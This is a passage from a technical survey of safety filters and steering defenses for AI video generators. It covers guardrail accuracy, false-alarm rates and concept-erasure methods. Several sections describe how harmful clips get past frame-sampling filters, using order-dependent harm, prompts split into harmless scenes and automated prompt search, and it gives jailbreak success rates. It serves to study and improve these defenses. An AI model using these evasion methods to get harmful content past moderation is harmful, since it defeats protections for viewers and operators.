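Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on a video and $\theta$ its parameters. If the product is positive, a training step on $i$ also reduces the loss on $j$. They kept a training video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos of its own category and not negative on the whole validation set. This left 48,337 videos. They describe that as 2.4% of SafeWatch's data, but they only had the 6.5% that was public, so they kept more than a third of it. Filtering raised the system's average accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7%.

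The test set has 535 generated clips, about six seconds long on average. The table gives the percentage of clips that each model assigned to the right class, with the number of clips in parentheses. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general-purpose models with no special training for moderation.

| Class | SafeLens | SafeWatch-8B | OmniGuard-7B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (78) | 92.3 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 86.8 |
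| Abuse (46) | 62.3 | 30.4 | 22.4 | 28.3 | 22.5 |
| Violence (67) | 65.7 | 71.1 | 41.3 | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Misinformation (75) | 76.4 | 50.2 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| Illegal (26) | 70.5 | 23.1 | 47.5 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| Extremism (98) | 89.8 | 62.9 | 15.0 | 47.6 | 64.6 |
| Safe (145) | 79.5 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 90.8 | 88.5 |
| Average | 76.7 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 59.1 | 58.9 |

SafeLens has the best average by far but the worst result on safe clips. It assigned 20.5% of them to a harmful category, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.4 and SafeWatch. At those rates, SafeLens would wrongly block about 20,000 videos for every 99,000 harmless requests, and each of the other two would block about 9,000. Harmless clips on an ordinary service are probably easier to recognize than those in a safety benchmark, so the real numbers should be lower. The 20.5% also has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points because the test included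 only 145 safe clips.

The slow stage causes much of this over-blocking. The probe alone correctly classified 87.6% of safe clips. The slow stage raised accuracy from 52.0% to 76.4% on misinformation and from 52.2% to 62.3% on abuse, but also flagged about 12 more harmless clips.

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. When Nahin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B in the standard way, its accuracy on misinformation rose from 3.1% to 85.3%, but its accuracy on safe clips fell from 95.6% to 45.0%.

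The scores on harmful clips don't translate directly into blocking rates. A model that labels an abuse clip as violence gets no credit in this table, although a filter would still block the clip. The category boundaries are also specific to this dataset, which puts gore under extremism, graphic violence under violence, and terrorism under illegal activities. SafeLens learned these boundaries from thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5.4 had to infer them from a prompt. The general models may therefore catch more of the harmful clips than the table suggests.

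Scoring also explains part of SafeWatch's poor results. Chen and colleagues counted harmless videos within each category, so a model could earn points in a category by correctly not flagging them. Nahin and colleagues moved those videos into the "safe" class. SafeWatch's accuracy on generated videos of illegal activities was 76.2% in Chen and colleagues' test and 23.1% in Nahin and colleagues' test.

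Written reasoning may contribute little. The slow stage averaged 69.7% without the captions and probabilities from the fast stage, less than the 73.1% of the probe alone. With the probabilities added, the slow stage averaged 75.4%. In one example, the model changed its answer from safe to misinformation after receiving the probe's probability of 0.64 for misinformation.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning in text guardrails by training a reasoning guard and then removing only the reasoning. Accuracy didn't fall, and a small model that outputs only labels needed about a hundredth of the computation. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Reasoning could matter more for video, where a verdict may depend on how several events relate.

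### Setting the balance between misses and false alarms

A children's service may accept many false alarms to avoid a single violent clip, while a news site can't. Yang, Mei and colleagues made this balance part of training. Their model assigns each video a set of harmful categories and receives a reward based on the overlap with the correct set:

$$R=\frac{TP}{TP+\alpha\,FP+\beta\,FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct categories, $FP$ the number of wrong ones and $FN$ the number missed. Suppose a video shows violence and abuse. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, a model that reports only violence gets a reward of 0.5, and one that reports violence, abuse and extremism gets 0.67. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1.5$, the rewards become 0.4 and 0.8, so the model learns to report more categories.

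The developer chooses a target ratio of misses to false alarms, overall or for each category. During training, the method compares the actual ratio with the target and adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On 820 real videos from SafeWatch-Bench, this training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average overlap with the correct labels from 40.7% to 75.4%. InternVL3.5-38B, a general model about five times as large, reached 60.6%.

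An operator who wants a different balance has to retrain the model. Changing the threshold in SafeLens requires no retraining, but the threshold only determines which clips get slower reasoning, so it gives less direct control over false alarms.

### Attackers, other policies and disputed labels

The tests of SafeWatch and SafeLens measure accuracy on known categories. Nobody selected the clips to fool the detector, so the results are weak evidence of how well either would work against an adaptive attacker. SafeLens samples at most one frame per second, so it would miss a half-second flash of gore about half the time. The Cosmos filter checks every frame, so it would be more likely to catch the flash. It therefore makes sense to run a lightweight frame check alongside a guardrail model.

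Accuracy under one policy also doesn't fully carry over to another. When Chen and colleagues reworded and reordered SafeWatch's policies, its accuracy fell to 64.7%. When they changed each policy to allow one subcategory it had prohibited, accuracy fell to 64.5% overall and 49.2% on abuse. GPT-4o lost less than two points in either test, but it started from a much lower accuracy. SafeWatch seems to have partly memorized its six policies during fine-tuning.

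It did better on three new policies, scoring 81.8% on child safety, 87.8% on firearms and 78.5% on road accidents. Its lead over GPT-4o on these ranged from slight to clear. Operators with unusual rules would still have to test the model on their own examples. The model can't check facts, so it has to judge misinformation from signs of manipulation and other cues in the video.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Some would call the man in red syrup a violent scene and others a kitchen accident, but a benchmark records only one answer. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, a second guardrail model agreed with the study's automated judge at a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In a blinded audit by 50 people, 96.1% of the judge's flags were correct, but the judge missed about a sixth of what the auditors considered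 harmful. Because labels are this uncertain, a difference of a few points between two guardrails may reflect only whose judgment the benchmark recorded.

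## A proof and a shuffling experiment on frame-by-frame checks

Some harm exists only in the order of a video's frames, and a check that scores each frame separately can't detect it, however good its image classifier is. Yuxin Cao, Fusen Guo and colleagues proved this in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, published in September 2026, and then measured how often video generators produce clips with this kind of harm.

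### The proof

Let a clip $V$ consist of frames $f_1,\dots,f_T$, and let $s(f_t)$ be the harm score, between 0 and 1, that a classifier gives frame $f_t$. The check blocks the clip if the highest score is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$b(V)=\max_{1\le t\le T}s(f_t)>\tau$$

Reordering the frames produces a new clip $V_\pi$ with the same scores in a different order. The maximum of a list doesn't depend on its order, so $b(V_\pi)=b(V)$ and both clips get the same verdict.

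A four-frame clip might show a hiker on a path, the hiker near a cliff edge, the hiker at the edge, and then an empty cliff top. In this order, it looks like a fatal fall. Played backward, it shows someone at a viewpoint who then walks away. If the classifier scores the frames 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.02, the maximum is 0.30 in both directions, so any threshold on the maximum either passes both clips or blocks both. A threshold of 0.45 misses the fall, while a threshold of 0.25 also blocks the reversed clip and many other harmless videos of people at viewpoints.

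NVIDIA's Cosmos filter applies this rule with scores of 0 and 1. The majority rule in *VBench++* has the same weakness because it only counts flagged frames.

The argument extends to some encoders that process a whole video. Suppose an encoder turns each frame into a vector $\psi(f_t)$, pools the vectors with a symmetric operation $\oplus$, such as a sum or an average, and passes the result to a final network $\Phi$:

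$$g(V)=\Phi\big(\oplus_t\,\psi(f_t)\big)$$

If the four hiker frames become the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 1), their average is (1.5, 1) whether the clip plays forward or backward. The final network receives the same input for both clips, so training cannot make it tell them apart. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves that when the possible elements are countable, any function that ignores their order can be written as a function of a sum over them. The possible digital frames are countable, so this pooled form covers essentially every check that ignores order.

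### Models that receive position information

The proof doesn't apply to a model that uses each frame's position in the sequence. *Expanding Language-Image Pretrained Models for General Video Recognition* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduces such an encoder, X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a text. X-CLIP adds a position vector to each frame's features, then combines them with a small transformer and averages the result.

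In practice, X-CLIP barely used frame order in the tests for *The Temporal Moderation Gap*. On 168 real clips of human actions, its average similarity score was 0.2429 for the original clips and 0.2430 after their frames were shuffled. However, a single frame is often enough to recognize an ordinary action, so X-CLIP may not have needed the order. The researchers limit their conclusion to this encoder and these clips.

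Video language models, the basis of guardrails such as SafeWatch, can also pick up the order of frames from the sequence in which they process them. In *Causality Matters* (2025), reversing only the position labels slightly lowered the probability that the models answered correctly, while reversing the frames themselves lowered it much more.

These models vary in how much they use frame order. *ORDO* (2026) found that shuffling or reversing the frames lowered standard models' accuracy on a test of motion understanding by about 9 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 24 to 30 points in models with special training in frame order, which suggests that developers can teach a model to rely on order. *Moment-Video* (2026) found losses of only 2.4 to 7.9 points on questions about brief events. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) found no statistically clear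 advantage for the true frame order in 38 of 41 comparisons.

A guardrail built on such a model could therefore still judge a clip mostly from its individual frames. These tests measured general video understanding rather than moderation, so an operator would have to run a shuffling test on the guardrail itself to find out whether it does.

### Harmful frames that the check never scored

The proof concerns a check that scores every frame. Many checks score only a sample of frames, so they can also fail because they never scored a harmful frame that the classifier would have flagged. Scoring more frames fixes this, even if the check ignores their order.

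*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* gives an upper limit on the chance of catching a short burst of harm. Suppose a check samples $k$ of $N$ frames, and every frame is equally likely to be in the sample. A burst of $d$ harmful frames then contains $kd/N$ sampled frames on average. The chance that it contains at least one can't exceed that average. With 8 sampled frames out of 97 and a burst of 6,

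$$\frac{kd}{N}=\frac{8\times 6}{97}\approx 0.49$$

The check therefore has at most a 49% chance of scoring any of the harmful frames. If it picks the eight frames completely at random, the chance is lower, about 41%, because two or more of the sampled frames sometimes land in the same burst. The burst would last about a quarter of a second in a four-second clip of 97 frames. Scoring all 97 frames would remove this failure but take about 12 times as many classifier runs.

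Longer videos make the problem worse if the number of sampled frames stays the same. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, replaced four seconds of ordinary videos with violent, criminal or pornographic footage. They asked five video language models whether the videos contained that kind of material. Each model wrongly answered "no" for 93% to 100% of the videos.

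Sampling alone probably doesn't explain rates this high, because a model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video would get a frame from about half of all four-second inserts. The models probably also failed to flag harmful frames they did receive. Cao and colleagues found evidence for this in one model, whose image encoder alone recognized harmful videos more reliably than the full model did.

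### What got past a reconstructed filter

The proof doesn't establish that generators produce clips whose harm lies only in the order of their frames. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* tested this with a filter built from open-source parts. A keyword blocklist checked the prompt, and an image classifier called Q16 scored eight evenly spaced frames of each 97-frame clip.

They took their prompts from two of the three kinds of "temporal risk" that Miao and colleagues defined in *T2VSafetyBench*. In sequential-action risk, each frame looks harmless but the action as a whole is unsafe. In coherent-contextual risk, the harm comes from how separate elements, such as subtitles, connect over time. The comparison covered 52 sequential-action prompts and 71 coherent-contextual ones.

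LTX-Video, an open-weight generator, made four clips from each prompt, each with a different random seed. The video language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged eight frames of each clip in order. An attempt succeeded if the clip passed the filter and the judge labeled it harmful.

With unmodified prompts, 12.5% of clips succeeded for the sequential-action targets, and 32.7% of those targets had at least one success in four clips. If every clip had the same independent chance of success, about 41% of targets would have had at least one, so some targets were evidently easier than others. None of the coherent-contextual prompts succeeded.

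A paraphrase, a method that splits the request into harmless scenes, and an automated prompt search succeeded on 29% to 44% of the sequential-action targets. None did significantly better than the unmodified prompts on seeds that the search hadn't used. Four other generators, including Wan2.1, produced successful clips for 29% to 46% of 40 sequential-action targets each, using one seed.

The researchers then scored all 97 frames of each of the 107 successful clips from the four prompting methods. In 35 clips, Q16 flagged a frame that the sampled check had skipped. The other 72 passed on every frame. For the unmodified prompts, clips that passed on every frame reached 25.0% of the sequential-action targets. That is the better estimate of how often harm went undetected because it depended on the order of the frames, although it still depends on Q16 and its threshold.

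The researchers set the threshold to block 5% of harmless clips, but they based it on only 30 clips. Resampling those clips gave thresholds from 0.28 to 0.88. Across that range, the 32.7% figure varied from 27% to 62%, so the gap is real for this filter but its size is very uncertain. The rates are also weak evidence of how common such harm is among ordinary requests, because the benchmark's prompts were designed to produce it.

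It is also unclear how similar the filter is to those of commercial services. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on output frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, plus a multimodal reasoning model trained on the company's content policies. This is considerably more than Q16 on eight frames. OpenAI reported that its checks blocked at least 95% of unsafe videos in each of six categories, but none of those categories isolated harm that depends on the order of frames. OpenAI shut down the Sora 2 models on September 24, 2026, according to its *Video generation with Sora*. The experiment's results apply more directly to simple frame filters like the one in Cosmos.

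### A stronger model on single frames

A better image classifier might detect hints that Q16 misses. To test this, the researchers took 29 saved clips that had passed Q16 on every frame and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL one frame at a time. It flagged 7 of the clips (24.1%). With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 42%.

The wording of the question probably lowered the result. For sequential-action clips, the prompt asked whether a single image showed something unsafe "that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames," which, taken literally, no single image can show. Asking about injury or dangerous behavior would have been a fairer test of a stronger per-frame check.

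### What people recognized

The researchers also recruited 110 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 61 saved clips that had passed the sampled check and 64 harmless controls. Each person saw clips in only one form, such as the original video or a shuffled version, and rated how strongly each clip showed the harmful theme from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block.

| Form | Clips that passed the check, blocked (%) | Harmless controls, blocked (%) |
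|---|---|---|
| Original order | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Eight still frames | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Shuffled | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| Reversed | 12.9 | 5.0 |
| Single frame | 9.8 | 4.6 |

Shuffling a video's 97 frames leaves it flickering and hard to follow, so the block rate may have dropped from 70.6% to 16.0% only because people no longer understood it. The reversed clips are more informative because their motion stays smooth, and people blocked even fewer of them. For single frames from clips that had passed Q16 on every frame, the block rate was 5.4%, about the same as for the controls. These results are good evidence that much of the harm came from the order of the frames.

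The 70.6% figure is a less reliable estimate of what a user would get past the filter. The automated search produced most of the saved clips, and none came from the unmodified prompts. The judge had also selected the clips as harmful before people rated them. The raters used the judge's description of the harm, which may have encouraged them to look for danger in the sequence and rate single frames lower.

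For clips in their original order, a majority of raters agreed with 87% of the judge's harmful verdicts. The researchers used this figure to lower their main success rate from 32.7% to 28.5%. That correction assumes the judge was equally accurate on clips from unmodified prompts.

### An order-aware detector and its false alarms

As a remedy, the researchers propose a detector that reads the frames in order. They measured it by AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

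Here the positive examples were clips in their original order, and the negative examples were the same clips shuffled. The detector reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the human ratings. A frame-by-frame check gets exactly 0.50 because it gives each clip and its shuffled version the same score.

The 0.74 is partly circular. The detector was the same Qwen model that had originally judged the clips harmful, so the positive examples were ones it had tended to score highly. It was also poor at recognizing when shuffling had removed the harm. It called 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of the human raters did so for only 11%.

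A detector also needs a long enough stretch of video for frame order to matter. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* tested lightweight guards on 0.75-second chunks. A guard that ignored frame order within each chunk let through about as few harmful frames as guards trained to use that order.

An AUC against shuffled clips is almost useless for estimating over-blocking, because users don't normally ask for shuffled videos. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* doesn't set a false positive rate for the detector. The closest evidence is that Qwen classified none of the 64 harmless controls as harmful. With so few clips, the true false positive rate could still be almost 5%, or about 4,500 wrongful blocks per 99,000 harmless requests. The controls also came from plainly harmless prompts. Stunts, contact sports and slapstick would be a harder test, because they can look dangerous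 in sequence and still be legitimate.

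## Paired-generation experiments: steering with text guidance

Steering changes a video instead of blocking it, so researchers can see its effect only by comparing videos generated from the same prompt with and without the defense. Ideally, both videos use the same random seed, which fixes the starting noise. Researchers use harmful prompts to measure how much harm the defense removes and harmless prompts to measure how much it damages legitimate videos.

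Published results are mostly averages for each condition, which don't show how the videos in each pair differ. If 70 of 100 videos are harmful without the defense and 40 are harmful with it, the defense may have fixed 30 videos, or it may have fixed 35 and made 5 harmless ones harmful.

### Subtracting an unsafe description

Text-based safety guidance began with Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced for image generators in 2023. The operator describes the content to avoid, by default with 20 keywords such as "violence" and "nudity." At every denoising step, the network estimates the noise three times: without a prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), with the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and with the unsafe description ($\epsilon_u$). In the form that Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion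 Models*, use, the sampler combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

This is classifier-free guidance with one more term, which pushes the image away from the description. Suppose that for one number in the latent, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is 0, the prompt term is 1.0 and the unsafe term is 0.8. With $w=7.5$ and $\mu=5$, the result is

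$$7.5\times 1.0-5\times 0.8=3.5$$

Without the safety term, the result would be 7.5. The correction is large because the prompt and the description shift this number in the same direction. If the description did not affect the number, the result would stay at 7.5.

A harmless prompt can also share some directions with the unsafe description, so the method adapts $\mu$ to both instead of keeping it constant. Stronger settings still reduce quality. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using MMA-Diffusion, a list of prompts from an automated attack that tries to elicit nudity. The strongest setting lowered the attack success rate only from 95.7% to 83.7%. On ordinary captions, it also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text, from 31.3 to 28.5.

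### SAFREE: filtering the prompt's embedding

Yoon and colleagues' method, SAFREE, mainly changes the text embedding. The operator again supplies descriptions of unsafe content, and their embeddings define an unsafe subspace. SAFREE then removes each token (a word or part of a word) from the prompt in turn, averages the embeddings of the remaining tokens and measures how far this average is from the subspace. If removing a token moves the prompt away from the subspace, that token was probably pulling it closer.

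SAFREE flags a token if its distance exceeds the average for the other tokens by more than 1%. If the others average 1.00 and removing "naked" gives 1.03, SAFREE flags "naked." It then replaces the token's embedding $e$ with

$$e'=P_{\text{prompt}}\,(1-P_{\text{unsafe}})\,e$$

The factor $1-P_{\text{unsafe}}$ removes the part of the embedding that lies in the unsafe subspace. $P_{\text{prompt}}$ then moves the result back into the space of the prompt's embeddings, because the picture gets worse if the network receives an input that is too unfamiliar.

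In a two-dimensional example where the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis, removing the unsafe part turns the embedding (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). If the prompt's space is the diagonal line y = x, projecting back onto it gives (0.4, 0.4). This restores two thirds of the unsafe part, so the filter can weaken a concept without removing it.

SAFREE also adapts how long the filter acts. The number of filtered steps is

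$$t'=10\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p')\big)$$

rounded to a whole number, where $p$ is the original prompt embedding and $p'$ the projected one. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the projection leaves the direction of the embedding unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the filter acts for 5 steps. If the two embeddings are perpendicular, it acts for 7. Afterward the network receives the original prompt again. During the filtered steps, SAFREE also weakens some coarse features of the latent, which carry the overall layout and style.

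### VideoEraser: filtering plus noise guidance

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, combined both approaches for video. Their system first adjusts the prompt embedding much as SAFREE does, except that it moves flagged tokens back onto a single direction, the prompt's average embedding. It then guides the noise estimate:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\big[(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)\big]$$

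Here $w$ multiplies the unsafe term too, so $\mu\approx0.67$ has the same effect as 5 did in the earlier formula. VideoEraser computes the weight anew at each step:

$$\mu=1000\cdot\frac{t}{T}\cdot d$$

The step number $t$ counts up from 0, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $d$ is the difference between $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_u$, averaged over all frames. For example, $d=0.001$ halfway through the run gives $\mu=0.5$. If $d$ is greater than 1, the system sets $\mu$ to zero, because the request is probably unrelated to the unsafe concept. Every frame gets the same weight $\mu$, which should make transitions smoother. The weight grows during the run so that the guidance doesn't disturb the composition, which forms early.

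Xu and colleagues argue that this resists attacks better than an ordinary negative prompt, which replaces $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with $\epsilon_u$. If an attacker finds a prompt for which $\epsilon_p$ equals $\epsilon_u$, the negative prompt's guidance cancels out and leaves the unsafe estimate. But in VideoEraser's published formula, $\mu$ also falls to zero when the two estimates are equal, so VideoEraser's correction would disappear too, although the factor of 1,000 at least makes this gap narrow.

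### How much harm the two methods removed from video

Both teams used 296 harmful prompts from SafeSora, a collection of video requests. Yoon and colleagues generated videos with ZeroScope and CogVideoX-5B and had GPT-4o judge 16 frames from each as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues used AnimateDiff and had GPT-4o score each video from 0 to 100, so the last column of the table shows an average score rather than a share of videos. Each cell gives the result without the defense, then with it. The numbers of prompts were calculated from Yoon and colleagues' percentages.

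| Category (prompts) | SAFREE on ZeroScope, unsafe videos (%) | SAFREE on CogVideoX-5B, unsafe videos (%) | VideoEraser on AnimateDiff, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (166) | 71.7 / 50.6 | 80.1 / 59.0 | 75.7 / 42.7 |
| Racism (45) | 73.3 / 57.8 | 73.3 / 64.4 | 76.0 / 41.8 |
| Sexual (33) | 51.5 / 18.2 | 75.8 / 30.3 | 90.0 / 29.4 |
| Animal abuse (27) | 66.7 / 37.0 | 92.6 / 48.1 | 71.9 / 31.9 |
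| Terrorism (25) | 76.0 / 52.0 | 76.0 / 56.0 | 51.2 / 43.6 |

Over all 296 prompts, SAFREE reduced unsafe videos from 70% to 47% on ZeroScope and from 79% to 55% on CogVideoX. It worked best on sexual content, perhaps because a few specific words usually express it. On racism prompts, it prevented only 4 of CogVideoX's 33 unsafe videos, which could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested the alternatives on AnimateDiff. The average score over the five categories was 72.9 without a defense, 68.8 with a negative prompt, 48.9 with SAFREE and 37.9 with VideoEraser. In the terrorism category, the negative prompt and SAFREE both scored worse than no defense, one slightly and the other clearly.

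VideoEraser also did better than SAFREE on existing lists of jailbreak prompts for nudity. On the longest prompts from Ring-A-Bell, another automated attack, it reduced AnimateDiff's attack success rate from 92.6% to 26.3%, while SAFREE reduced it to 57.9%. On MMA-Diffusion, VideoEraser reduced the rate from 65.5% to 21.2%, and SAFREE reduced it to 39.6%. Both attacks were developed against image generators, and the prompts were not adapted to VideoEraser, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

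### What steering did to harmless videos

Xu and colleagues tested quality by removing one kind of object, garbage trucks, and then requesting nine unrelated kinds, such as churches and parachutes. An image classifier measured how recognizable each object was in the videos.

| Defense on AnimateDiff | Recognition of the removed object (%) | Recognition of the other objects (%) | Aesthetic score |
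|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 73.6 | 87.5 |
| Embedding stage only | 48.4 | 49.7 | 87.5 |
| Noise guidance only | 11.9 | 60.2 | 87.1 |
| Both | 3.9 | 58.7 | 87.5 |

The embedding stage alone damaged the other objects as much as the one it was supposed to remove. Noise guidance produced most of the benefit. With both stages, recognition of the requested objects fell by 15 points, a loss that a test of visual quality alone would have missed because the videos looked as good as before. In a broader test with ten removed objects, recognition of the others fell from over 70% to 45% with SAFREE and to 60% with VideoEraser.

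Yoon and colleagues measured quality only for images, where SAFREE barely changed the CLIP score (31.3 without it, 31.1 with it). This suggests that good results on images don't guarantee good results on video. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *CleanVideo* that video is harder because a concept emerges gradually and varies across frames and denoising steps, so a fixed intervention can miss it or cause blur, jitter and distortion. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) adds that existing methods may become less stable on complex prompts.

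Xu and colleagues report that VideoEraser also outperformed the alternatives on four other video models, including CogVideoX. It worked better on concrete targets than on abstract ones. For example, it reduced recognition of five celebrities from 60% to 5% on average, but recognition of five artists' styles only from 93% to 55%. Generation took 1.4 times as long, mainly because of the additional noise estimate at each step.

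### Newer methods, tested on images

SAFREE decides what to filter from the prompt alone. Safe Text embedding Guidance, which Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed for images, also takes the emerging picture into account. At each step, a safety classifier $g$ scores the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$, and the system moves the text embedding $c$ in the direction that raises this score:

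$$c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g(\hat x_0)$$

The step size $\rho$ sets how strong the correction is. A prompt with no suspicious words can still trigger a correction if the picture starts to look unsafe. But the system has to trace the effect of the embedding back through the generator, which could take a great deal of compute for a large video model.

*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the unsafe description with a set of unsafe images that sampling should avoid. Some of the same researchers followed this with Safety-Guided Flow in 2026. According to *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026), Safety-Guided Flow gives a common mathematical account of such methods and identifies a critical time window when safety guidance should be active.

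Choi and Yoon's experiments support the importance of early steps. With their method on an eight-step image generator, 26.6% of Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts succeeded. When they skipped guidance at only the first step, 58.2% succeeded, close to the 64.6% without any defense. VideoEraser, by contrast, applies almost no guidance at the start. It's unclear which schedule is better for video because the methods and generators differ so much. Shifting the same guidance from early to late steps in one video model would be a useful test.

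#### Fewer steps

Most steering methods rely on many small corrections. A generator with four or eight steps allows only a few, so each must be larger and may spoil the picture. On the eight-step generator, a version of FLUX, the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts succeeded 64.6% of the time with no defense, 65.8% with Safe Text embedding Guidance, and 72.2% with Safety-Guided Flow.

Choi and Yoon instead change the velocity that the network predicts. In their notation, $t$ falls from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean image, the reverse of Wan's. They add the following term, times a strength setting, to the velocity:

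$$\Delta v=\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1-g(\hat x_0)}$$

Here $g$ is the estimated probability that the finished image is unsafe. The sampler subtracts the velocity, so adding this term lowers that probability. Dividing by the second denominator multiplies the correction by 10 at $g=0.9$, but by only 1.1 at $g=0.1$. The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9 at $t=0.9$ and 1 at $t=0.5$, so early corrections are the strongest. Choi and Yoon cap this factor because it becomes infinite at $t=1$.

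On a four-step generator, the method reduced attack success on the nudity prompts from 70.9% to 15.2%. It was less effective on violence, where success fell from 80.8% to 49.6%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions didn't change, partly because a prompt filter lets the system edit the velocity only if the prompt's embedding is close enough to a list of unsafe words. The filter avoids unnecessary computation and protects harmless requests, but a disguised prompt that passes it gets no correction.

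Choi and Yoon also argue that editing embeddings works less well with newer text encoders such as T5, which spread the meaning of a sentence over all its tokens. SAFREE's video results don't clearly support this. SAFREE reduced unsafe videos by 30% for CogVideoX, which uses a T5 encoder, and by 33% for ZeroScope, which uses an older kind of encoder.

#### Deciding when to steer

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) presents an add-on for existing steering methods. Those methods usually use one unsafe description to decide what to avoid, whether it is present, how to correct the image and when to stop. The new system makes these decisions separately at each step. It estimates how strongly the current image tends toward unsafe content and how much a correction would interfere with the legitimate part of the prompt. It then applies a strong correction, a milder one that protects the prompt, or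 no correction beyond the existing method's.

The table gives its results for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle columns show attack success rates on nudity prompts, and the CLIP scores come from ordinary captions.

| Defense | Ring-A-Bell (%) | MMA-Diffusion (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 96.2 | 31.38 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1 | 88.1 | 29.28 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8 | 29.7 | 28.13 |
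| Safe Latent Diffusion + Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9 | 16.9 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 60.1 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 42.3 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5 | 16.7 | 30.36 |

Adding Decoupled Safety Control to SAFREE cut the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion by almost three quarters. Images matched ordinary captions slightly less well, and each took only 0.16 seconds longer to generate. All five parts of the system seem to matter, since removing any one raised the attack success rate to between 39% and 49%. The method also worked on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Video would be a harder test, because a system whose decision changes from step to step might affect some frames more than others.

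### Conflicts between safety directions

An operator usually wants to prevent several kinds of harm at once, but putting them all into one unsafe description can make the defense much weaker. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested Safe Latent Diffusion on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* and varying the unsafe description.

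| Unsafe description | Harmful images from sexual prompts (%) | Harmful images from violent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

The directions that lead away from different harms can partly oppose each other. Suppose avoiding sexual content means changing one number in the latent by −1.0 and avoiding hate means changing it by +0.6. If the combined description produces the average, the change is only −0.2. Xiang and colleagues found that the directions also shift relative to each other during generation, so no fixed mixture is right at every step.

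It is less certain that the wrong description makes things worse than no defense. The increase from 67.2% to 72.4% is small for 500 prompts. In further tests in *When Safety Collides*, the increase nearly vanished with more detailed keywords and reversed slightly on Stable Diffusion 3. Combining categories weakened the defense more consistently. With SAFREE, for example, the sexual description alone reduced the share of harmful images from sexual prompts to 32.6%, but all categories together reduced it only to 63.0%.

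As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues compute a direction for each category at every step and use only the one most similar to the direction of the prompt. On a wider set of prompts from *T2VSafetyBench*, this reduced the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% with Safe Latent Diffusion, but only from 41.5% to 37.5% with SAFREE. With noise guidance, the method needs a separate noise estimate for every category, which would take much more computation on a video generator. It also corrects only one harm at a time, so a request that combines two harms might get through.

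Xiang and colleagues tested only images, but these conflicts matter for the video results too. Xu and colleagues defined a separate list of concepts to remove for each SafeSora category, so their figures probably reflect the favorable case, in which the kind of harm is known in advance.

### Steering a model that has already unlearned a concept

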